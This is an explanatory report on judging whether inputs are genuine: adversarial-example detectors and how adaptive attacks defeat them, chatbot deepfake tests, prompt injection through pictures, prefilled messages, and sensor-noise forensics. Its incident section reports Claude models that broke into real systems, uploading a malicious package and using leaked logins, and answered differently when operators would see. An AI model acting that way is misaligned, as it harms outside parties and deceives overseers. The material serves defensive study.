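The researchers tested the detector on three datasets of small images. They first trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, then trained it on one kind and tested it on four others. Finally, on two of the datasets, they used attacks that took the detector into account.

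| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Known attacks | 91% to 99.95% |
| Unseen attacks | 90% to 99.8% |
| Adaptive attacks, CIFAR-10 | 77% to 82%, mean 79.3% |
| Adaptive attacks, STL-10 | 81% to 86%, mean 83.8% |

The results on unseen attacks are encouraging, because a detector that had only memorised the traces of one attack would have done much worse. Under adaptive attacks, this detector also beat four older methods that measure distances or densities among features, including the Mahalanobis distance, one of the out-of-distribution scores. The best of the four averaged 69% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on STL-10.

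An AUROC of 79.3% is still a weak basis for blocking inputs. If the detector's scores for genuine and adversarial pictures follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a detection rate of about 31% at a false positive rate of 5%. The assumption seems reasonable, since it gives a detection rate of 93% for one known attack with an AUROC of 98.7%, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 92.85%. So an attacker who knows about the detector may get roughly two out of three pictures past it. The detector could do even worse, because an adaptive test measures only one particular attack, and a better one may exist.

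### Why earlier detectors failed

Early detectors relied on the plausible idea that adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than ordinary ones. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued for this in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Their statistical test could recognise sets of 10 to 100 inputs that contained adversarial examples. To catch individual adversarial inputs, they trained the classifier with an extra class for them.

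Carlini and Wagner tested this detector and nine others against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, including its parameters, and the third knows its training method but has no access to the finished detector. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors.

The extra class shows how misleading a test against the first kind of attacker can be. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples produced by a strong attack that didn't account for the detector. But the extra class is another label, so an attacker who knows about it can search for an image that gets the desired label instead. That attack succeeded every time, and the detector increased the average size of the change it needed by only about 10%, from an L₂ distance of 2.05 to 2.26.

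Another method estimated how densely the training images clustered around an input's features, and flagged inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10 photographs it failed even without an adaptive attack, because in 80% of cases the adversarial image lay in a denser region than the original.

Blurring the picture before classification seemed to help, since it removed 80% of the adversarial examples that the attack had pushed only just past the boundary between two labels. But blurring is a fixed calculation, so the attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. An attack that did this needed no larger change to the picture than before. The same approach may also work against newer detectors that compare a picture with blurred or shifted copies.

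The most effective of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off and flagged a picture if the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. A less persistent tester might have stopped there and reported a robust defence. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack's formula guided the search poorly, and after they reformulated it, 98% of attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the required change was about five times larger, but people still couldn't see it.

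Researchers kept breaking the defences that others proposed. Zhang and colleagues recount that one re-examination circumvented seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and that another broke all thirteen it examined from 2018 to 2020. Training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels has resisted attacks better, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against other types of change.

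### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detection and robust classification is smaller than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture of a stop sign, whereas a robust classifier has to recognise the stop sign anyway.

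His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *e* for an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within distance *e* of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. When it receives a possibly altered image *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
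2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all images within distance *e*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. (If there is none, guess.)

Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most *e*/2 to get *x̂*. The detector is robust within *e* of *x*, so any label it gives there is correct. If it accepts *x̂*, the label is correct because *x̂* is within that distance. If it rejects *x̂*, the search will find an image that it accepts, since it accepts *x*, which is within *e*/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different image *x″* first, but the label will still be correct. The distance from *x* to *x″* is at most the distance from *x* to *x̂* plus the distance from *x̂* to *x″*, so at most *e*/2 + *e*/2 = *e*.

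The classifier is therefore robust at distance *e*/2 wherever the detector is robust at *e*. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111, so a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Nobody could run the search in this classifier's second step by checking every candidate image. With a limit of 4/255, each colour value has nine possible settings, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which makes 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, candidates. No efficient shortcut is known for ordinary neural networks.

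Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra training data. He used it to check the published results of 14 detectors, and found that 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L₂ distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. The 12 also included the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. Another team reported good detection of changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could simply replace one digit with another.

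Most of these teams had tested only against fixed attacks. The few mathematically guaranteed results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at up to 8/255.

The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at *e*/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at *e*, so progress on one problem would imply progress on the other. Several possibilities remain open:

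- A detector may tolerate changes up to twice as large as a classifier can, which could be useful in practice.
- An efficient detector might exist for a task where every robust classifier is too slow to run.
- The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual way of measuring an adversarial patch, such as a sticker, by the number of adjacent pixels it covers does not.
- The theorem concerns a fixed list of labels, while a VLM answers in free text. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some tasks with many valid answers, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than correcting the output.

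The first three don't rule out better detectors. The fourth suggests that a system that produces text may sometimes do better to focus on answering correctly than on deciding whether someone attacked it.

### The limit on judging by content alone

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes. A more general limit applies to every kind of input tampering and to any judge, human or machine, that can examine only the content.

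Suppose that half of all inputs are genuine and half are tampered with. Let *P* be the distribution of genuine inputs and *Q* the distribution of tampered ones. Any detector that gives a definite answer amounts to a set *A* of inputs that it flags. Its false positive rate is then *P*(*A*), and it misses a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the tampered inputs. Its overall error is

½ *P*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ (1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)))

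To make this as small as possible, the detector needs the set for which *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) is largest. The largest possible value of that difference is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. So the lowest possible error is

(1 − TV) / 2

a formula that *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) describes as well known. At TV = 1 the two kinds of input never overlap, and a perfect detector exists. At TV = 0 they are identical and nothing beats a coin toss, which is the case of an attacker who replays randomly chosen old footage of an unchanging corridor.

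An insurer might, for instance, sort photographs of damaged cars by how noisy they are:

| | Smooth | Normal | Grainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Tampered | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Grainy photographs are the only kind more common among tampered photographs than genuine ones, so the best detector flags all grainy photographs and no others. It catches 40% of the tampered photographs and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine ones. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The detector misses 60% of the tampered photographs, so its average error is (60% + 20%)/2 = 40%. A more sophisticated rule or a larger model can't do better if noise is the only evidence.

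By the same reasoning, the detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. At TV = 0.2, an insurer who tolerates false alarms on 5% of genuine photographs will catch at most 25% of the tampered ones. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives the maximum AUROC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 68% here. If only one photograph in 100 is tampered with, even most of the grainy ones are genuine, and accepting every photograph produces the fewest errors.

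Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between genuine photographs (*P*) and tampered ones (*Q*) in general. A detector's results give a lower bound for the data it was tested on. A detection rate of 93% with 5% false positives means TV is at least 0.88 for that attack, so known attacks can leave plenty of evidence. But the attacker chooses *Q*, and can bring it closer to *P* with better generators or adaptive attacks. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* that detectors of generated images face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to small changes, which worsens as real and fake images become more alike.

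Small changes can cause errors even when two classes never overlap. Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of road sign by one measurement, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one sign and between 1 and 2 for the other. The total variation distance (TV) between the classes is 1, and a threshold at 1 makes no mistakes. If an attacker can shift the measurement by 0.25, signs between 0.75 and 1.25 can end up on the wrong side, and the error rises to 25%. No other threshold does better. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) explain this limit in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. If an attacker can make two examples from different classes look identical, any classifier gets at most one right. The lowest possible error depends on how much of one class can be paired with the other in this way. Pydi and Jog (2019) calculate this minimum exactly for several simple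 distributions in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*.

### Costs, secrets and other evidence

One response to the limit is that TV will rarely be zero. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* argues that detection remains possible as long as there is some gap between real and generated images. A detector can then beat chance, but at a TV of 0.2 its error is still at least 40%.

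A small gap is more useful when the defender has several inputs from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves this for text. With *n* independent samples that are either all human or all generated, the total variation distance is at least 1 − 2exp(−*n*·TV²/2), where TV is the distance for a single sample. At TV = 0.2, 200 samples raise the distance to at least 0.96, which brings the lowest possible error below 2%. An insurer could use this against a customer who submits hundreds of doctored photographs. It is less useful for video, where neighbouring frames are far from independent, and it doesn't help when someone sends only one picture.

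The formula treats *Q* as given, but the attacker has to produce inputs that look ordinary and still achieve the attacker's goal. In the ETH Zurich study, a stricter limit on the change stopped nearly all of the targeted identity attacks. Attackers may also be unable to find an adversarial image even when one exists. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) uses this distinction between existing and being findable to design a classifier whose security, like that of an encryption scheme, depends on the attacker's limited computing time.

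How far this helps depends on which side has more resources. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that at least one of two things holds for every learnable classification task. Either an attacker with roughly the square of the defenders' computing resources can fool them all with a single attack, using inputs they can't distinguish from natural ones, or a defender with the same advantage can withstand all the weaker attackers. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct a case where a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than one who publishes a fixed model in advance. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, so it doesn't show that current VLMs have this advantage.

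Defenders can keep secrets as well. In that framework, the defender publishes the model and the rule for flagging inputs, but keeps secret a string of data that the rule depends on. In practice, a company can avoid revealing which detector it uses or choose its transformations at random. Transferability weakens this protection. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the randomised detector for digits without access to its parameters, 90% of the examples built on a substitute still worked. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can try out many variants through a model's paid interface or a private social media account, and publish only one that works. A patient attacker would therefore still get past a defence that stops 95% of attempts, because about one in 20 would get through.

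The remaining response is to use evidence beyond the picture's content, such as a signature, a second sensor's reading or the answer to an unpredictable challenge. *P* and *Q* then become distributions over the picture and the extra evidence together. Their total variation distance can't be smaller than for the picture alone, and it may be much larger. The replayed corridor footage has a TV of 0 when only the pictures are compared, but the attacker would struggle to make last night's recording show a light that the system switched on a second ago.

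The extra evidence must be something the attacker's change does not affect. An alteration can mislead a web search for the same picture. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search an altered photograph of Donald Trump, it returned results about Elon Musk. A hash check against the original file would have revealed the alteration.

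## Asking a model whether its input is genuine

Many people now ask chatbots whether a picture or video is real. The same question arises whenever an AI agent acts on a photograph, a web page or a saved conversation, though usually nobody asks it. A general-purpose model can examine the content, search the web for the event shown, or call a separate tool that reads a watermark or signature. These methods work in very different cases, but the model's reply often doesn't show which it used.

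### Three chatbots and 20 fake videos

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, describe a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating claims known to be false. Sora puts a moving logo on its videos, so the analysts used a free online tool to make a second version of each without the logo. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. A refusal to answer counted as a miss.

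| Chatbot | Missed, logo removed | Missed, logo visible | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The logo accounted for most of the difference, but Grok still attributed one marked video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. The chatbots also cited evidence for some of their wrong answers. When asked about an unmarked video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

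OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT rarely mentioned this. A reporter for The Decoder asked ChatGPT about a Sora clip that carried a signed record of its origin, and ChatGPT answered that the clip had no such record (*ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*).

Gemini did much better on images from Google's own generator. It recognised all five that NewsGuard tried, even with the visible watermark removed. Google attributes this to a tool in the Gemini app that looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to its images. The result is therefore probably weak evidence of what the model itself can see.

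NewsGuard used no genuine videos, so its test doesn't provide a false positive rate. The test is also old for this field. According to The Decoder, the chatbots were probably running Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### What newer models can see

The best models of mid-2026 are much better at one narrow version of the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 VLMs the same test that 1,667 adults had taken. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits one at a time. A third were real photographs, and the rest were versions of the same faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

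Until June 2026, the best models only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Two models released in July did better:

| | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% |
| Adults of all ages | 85% | 14% |

Fable 5 found every generated portrait, but a bank that relied on it would wrongly flag more than one in five honest customers. To separate how well an observer sees from how readily it says "AI", Kim and colleagues use two numbers from signal detection theory:

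*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

*c* = −½ (*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false positive rate))

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A negative *c* means a bias towards "AI", and a positive *c* means a bias towards "real".

Fable 5 has a detection rate of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 23.1%, after a small correction that is needed because a rate of 100% has an infinite *z* value. The *z* values of the corrected rates are 2.67 and −0.73, which give a *d′* of 3.41 and a *c* of −0.97. People in their twenties averaged a *d′* of 2.33 and a *c* near zero. If the underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, an observer with Fable 5's *d′* but a *c* of zero would detect about 96% of the fakes, with a false positive rate of about 4%.

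The operator of an ordinary detector could fix this by moving its threshold, but a chatbot doesn't have one. Its operator can instead reword the question or use the model's stated confidence, which has become more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and Fable 5 was about nine points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

A model's leaning can also change from one test to another. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., July 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake. Claude Opus 4.8 had called 68% of the real portraits fake in the other test, but in this one it accepted all 21 genuine images and missed 65% of the fakes. The pictures, the instructions and the share of fakes all differed between the tests, so the cause of the change is unclear.

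The other models did poorly on these images too. Gemini detected 52% of the fakes and an unspecified GPT model 23%. GLM-5.2 detected 90%, but it labeled every genuine image fake. The best commercial detector caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine images. Many of the images were small and heavily compressed, and some were real photographs in which a phone's AI editor had changed only one region. Deshmukh and colleagues consider these edited photographs the hardest kind, because almost everything in the picture is authentic.

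The models' answers were unstable even on the portraits. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different sets of labelled examples, and on average a model changed its verdict at least once on 26% of the images. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. Fable 5 was the most consistent, changing its verdict on 11%.

The models' reasons were also poor evidence. A common one was that a face looked too smooth. When models gave this reason for a generated portrait, their accuracy was 24 percentage points above average, but when they gave it for a real photograph, their accuracy was 78 points below average. The reason mostly accompanied the verdict "AI", whether or not that verdict was right. About half of the people admitted relying partly on intuition, while almost none of the models' explanations expressed any uncertainty.

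These results could overstate the models' ability. The generators date from July 2025, and the portraits had been online since August 2025 in a form that revealed which were real, so newer models may have trained on them. Also, unlike in the ETH Zurich study, nobody had altered the images to mislead the judge.

A model's visual judgement is also separate from its developer's watermark detector. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on 50 real faces and 350 generated ones. Shown a real face and a generated one together and asked to pick the fake, GPT-5.2 was right 82.5% of the time on average. In another test, Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on images with Google's SynthID watermark than on similar images without it. A model that could read the watermark from the pixels should have done better on the watermarked images. Salamon and colleagues suggest that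 adding the watermark may smooth away some of the flaws that the model uses to spot fakes.

### Teaching a model to find edits

Detecting local edits, such as a replaced face or an object painted into a real photograph, is a different task. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. On four collections with equal numbers of edited and authentic pictures, the model was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

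The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning. For each training picture, the model wrote eight answers, each with a chain of reasoning followed by a verdict and, if it thought the picture was edited, a box around the edit. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The scoring worked as follows:

- A wrong verdict scored 0.
- A correct "authentic" scored a fixed number *w*.
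- A correct "edited" scored the overlap between the model's box and the true one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, they share half a box out of a combined area of one and a half, so the answer scores ⅓. If *w* is too high, the model can learn to call every picture authentic and be rewarded for those that are.

Training raised average accuracy to 81% without using any examples of good explanations. Accuracy ranged from 95% on MagicBrush, a collection of edited photographs, to 59% on a collection of manipulated faces. All four test collections also supplied training pictures, so the 81% is weak evidence of how well the model would detect edits made with an unfamiliar program.

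On MagicBrush, the regions the system marked overlapped poorly with the true edits. The overlap averaged only 0.14, even after a second program refined the regions. The model was therefore often right that someone had edited a picture but wrong about where. It may have learned to recognise faint traces that the editing program left across the whole picture, although Udayanga and colleagues also show examples in which the model's reasoning refers to the actual edit.

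### Looking up the event

Human fact-checkers often look for conflicts between a picture of a public event and other records of that event. This can work even when the picture is convincing, because it doesn't depend on flaws in the pixels. However, it checks whether the event happened as presented rather than whether the picture is genuine, since a generated picture can show something that happened and a real photograph can carry a false date.

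*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a picture without a caption shows a factual situation, regardless of how the picture was made. It compares models that only look at the picture with models that can also search the web, run reverse image searches, read the pages they find and compare the picture with others.

| | Accuracy, looking only | Accuracy, with search | Sufficient evidence, looking only | Sufficient evidence, with search |
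|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76% | 82% | 9% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 62% | 6% | 33% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on factual and on false pictures.)

Search barely improved GPT-5.5's accuracy, but it let a reader check about half of the answers instead of almost none. It also didn't correct Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong leaning toward rejecting pictures. The model rejected 71% of the factual pictures without search and 70% with it. Skill at searching seems to matter at least as much as model size, since Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on good examples of such investigations and reached 79% accuracy, with sufficient evidence for 52% of the pictures.

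Video is harder. Yu, Yang and colleagues collected 222 manipulated videos for *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) and kept only those that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not recognise as manipulated from the video alone. A model then had to work out which parts of a video were likely to be authentic, search for those parts, compare the videos it found with the suspect one, and search again if they didn't explain everything. Starting from the authentic parts matters because searching for the false story may only find more copies of it.

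GPT-5.5 did best, but it identified every false element in only 43% of the videos. It found 99% of the false elements in videos that exaggerated or played down a real event with footage from elsewhere, and 82% in videos that joined unrelated clips into a new story. It found only 11% in videos with a swapped face and 17% in videos with an inserted AI-generated scene. Models tended to mistake generated material for ordinary splicing, or to stop searching before they had explained the whole manipulation. Yu and colleagues included no genuine videos, so the test doesn't show how often a search would find false grounds for suspicion.

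Searching also depends on someone having already published the answer. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In several cases the chatbots answered correctly only after the article appeared, and some cited it. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after the article was published.

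OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images and videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. Given OpenAI's point about links, the errors may reflect how the chatbots search more than what they can see. Full Fact published the number of errors but not the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its results.

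Many inputs have no published record to check them against. Newspapers don't report what happened in an office corridor last night, for example, and an insurer is usually the first to receive a photograph of a dented car.

### Instructions inside pictures

An attacker can control an agent without deceiving it about the scene, by putting an instruction on a poster or web page that the model then obeys. This is called prompt injection.

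A VLM receives data and commands through the same channel. Its encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The user's typed words become lists of the same kind, and the model processes them all as one sequence. Models have learned to read printed text, so the word "delete" in a picture can affect the output in much the same way as if the user had typed it.

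Developers mark where the user's message begins and ends, and train the model to give that message priority over anything it reads elsewhere. But this priority is learned, so it can fail on unusual inputs. Databases once had a similar problem, when text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A VLM has no such separation, because it needs to understand the data to do its job. Sometimes the user even wants it to follow the text in a picture, such as a photographed recipe.

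Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed to deceptive input. Such an agent takes a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and takes another screenshot to see the result. One screenshot can contain the user's notes, an email from a stranger and an advertisement. The browser tracks which website supplied each part of the page, but the screenshot contains only pixels. Signing the screenshot wouldn't restore the missing source information, since a signature would only confirm that the screenshot is a genuine record of what was on the screen.

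One small experiment used typed text to test whether models notice a planted instruction and whether they decline to follow it. A person supplied the idea, and Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, designed, ran and evaluated the experiment almost alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o received 50 tasks, such as investment advice and hiring decisions. Some runs included a planted note, supposedly from an earlier session, with harmful advice, such as favouring the company's own products because users had liked this. Half of the runs also included a warning that someone might have modified the model's inputs to test it, and an instruction to report any impulse that contradicted its values.

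| | Clearly identified the problem | Followed the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no warning | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no warning | 52% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, warned | 82% | 6% |

Neither model reported a planted note when there was none. The warning clearly helped GPT-4o, but the detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. In every run, with or without the warning, the model had to list three possible biases before it began the task, which is already a hint. AI models that knew the hypothesis scored the answers. Both tested models are old, and the notes were typed, so the percentages don't carry over directly to an agent reading a screenshot.

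Detection depended heavily on the note's wording, which an attacker can choose. Both models caught almost every note that openly recommended bias. But when a note presented the same kind of advice as good practice, such as leaving out competitors "for clarity and focus", GPT-4o almost never noticed, even with the warning.

### Messages the model did not write

An agent also reads its own past messages. A language model doesn't remember a conversation between one reply and the next, so the software sends it the whole transcript each time. Anyone who can edit the transcript can therefore make it appear that the model said something it didn't. The model normally has no secret key for signing its messages, so it has to judge from a message's style and content whether it wrote it.

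Researchers insert such text deliberately to see how a model continues, a technique called prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice the insertion. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those on which the model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer in one of three places: the model's reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its reply, or an earlier message. After the model continued, they asked it whether anyone had inserted any of its messages.

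Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged messages it had really written. The question left no room for reasoning, which probably lowered the detection rate. With the strongest prompting tested, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance also raised detection, but it produced more false positives, unlike in the experiment with planted notes.

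Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer 49% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. When the text was at the start of its reply, it more often continued the argument and then, when asked, said the words weren't its own. Differences in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while resistance depended much more on whether the text contradicted their usual preference.

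Some of the apparent recognition came from formatting artifacts. In one test with longer transcripts, the software that reloaded the messages had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's. Opus 4.5's answers cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed its answers considerably. Some models also labeled successful programming work as their own more often than failed work. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled nearly all the programming transcripts it saw as not its own, including most of its own successful ones.

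When Wang and colleagues replaced messages in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacements, and they did so rarely. But when asked directly, Opus 4.6 was the best at telling original messages from replaced ones, with an AUROC of 80%.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite error and treat genuine inputs as artificial. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet.

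In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository of code that programmers install. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model encountered real domain names and real protections against automated sign-ups, but usually explained them as parts of an elaborate simulation.

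To test whether the model could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but the surrounding context changed its interpretation.

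The misreading grew over time. The researchers interrupted copies of the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. After less than another tenth of the transcript, the share had fallen to about 15%. The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not see, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says it was wrong to rely at first on the model's own statements about what it believed.

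Better evidence that the target was real changed the model's statements more than its actions. When the model was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs of a real system to the preceding result. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued with its plan about as often as before. A model may therefore act as if its input were not genuine even when it correctly judges that it is.

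The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns from that point it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

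Mythos 5 did abandon its original plan in every run where a line in a tool's output stated explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not emulated. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the runs. The line was true of the original incident, but it was only text that the researchers had inserted. An attacker who controls a tool's output could just as easily insert a line saying that a real system is a simulation.

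## Forensic tools and watermarks

A model's verdict on its input can change with the wording of the question and the rest of its context. A forensic detector is a program outside the model that searches a media file for traces of a camera, an editor or a generator, and it normally gives the same file the same score every time. It still relies on the file's content, so the total variation limit applies to it too. One older method partly gets around that limit by comparing the file with other pictures from the same camera.

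### Matching a picture to its sensor

Each pixel on a camera sensor responds to light slightly differently. One might record 1% too much light in every picture, and its neighbour half a percent too little. The tutorial *Digital image forensics* describes the pattern of these differences as an unintentional watermark that the sensor leaves on every picture. Farid (2015) explains in *Photo Forensics* that this pattern can link a picture to a particular device because it is constant and distinctive. Lukas, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) proposed using it to find forged areas, which lack the camera's pattern.

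The calculation, as Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, set it out, starts by running each picture *I_i* from the camera through a denoising filter *F* and keeping what the filter removed:

*W_i* = *I_i* − *F*(*I_i*)

This residual contains the sensor's pattern, multiplied by the brightness of the picture, plus random noise. If *K* is the pattern, with a value of 0.01 for a pixel that reads 1% high, the best estimate of it from several pictures is

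*K* = Σ *W_i* *I_i* / Σ *I_i*²

calculated separately for each pixel. Suppose the pixel that reads 1% high has brightness values of 50, 100 and 200 in three pictures. The pattern contributes 0.5, 1 and 2 to the residuals, but random noise turns these into 1.5, 0 and 2.5. The estimate is (1.5 × 50 + 0 × 100 + 2.5 × 200) / (50² + 100² + 200²) = 575/52,500, or about 1.1%. Simply averaging the three ratios of residual to brightness would give 1.4%. The formula does better here because it gives more weight to bright pictures, in which the pattern is stronger.

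To test a questioned picture *J*, the examiner computes its residual and correlates it with the pattern expected at that brightness:

*ρ* = corr(*W_J*, *J* *K*)

A correlation of 0.02 can be statistically significant when it is averaged over millions of pixels. If the noise in four million pixels is independent, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√4,000,000 = 0.0005, so 0.02 is 40 standard deviations from zero. Finding a pasted object is harder because the examiner has to test small blocks. In a block of 10,000 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the same correlation is only two standard deviations from zero. Dark areas contain little of the pattern, and a fully overexposed sky contains none.

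The method requires the camera or other pictures from it, and an insurer usually has neither for a customer's phone. It suits a fixed security camera better because the operator can record the camera's pattern at installation and later detect a feed from a different camera. But it can't detect a replay of last night's corridor footage from the same camera, or a photograph of a monitor showing a flooded street, because both have the right pattern.

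Phones create further problems for the simple test, which works only if each pixel lines up with the same sensor cell as before. Cropping, scaling and digital zoom break that alignment. Many phones also correct lens distortion and merge several frames taken while the hand moves slightly, so one pixel in the finished picture can combine readings from several cells. Their noise reduction may remove part of the pattern along with the noise. The pattern does survive some processing. *Determining image origin and integrity using sensor noise* (Chen, Fridrich and colleagues, 2008) tested its method under JPEG compression, resizing and denoising, but this was before phones began to process pictures with neural networks.

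Processing can also cause false matches, because cameras with similar software leave similar artefacts. Goljan and colleagues filter these out before comparing pictures, but a filter designed for older cameras might not remove a new phone's artefacts.

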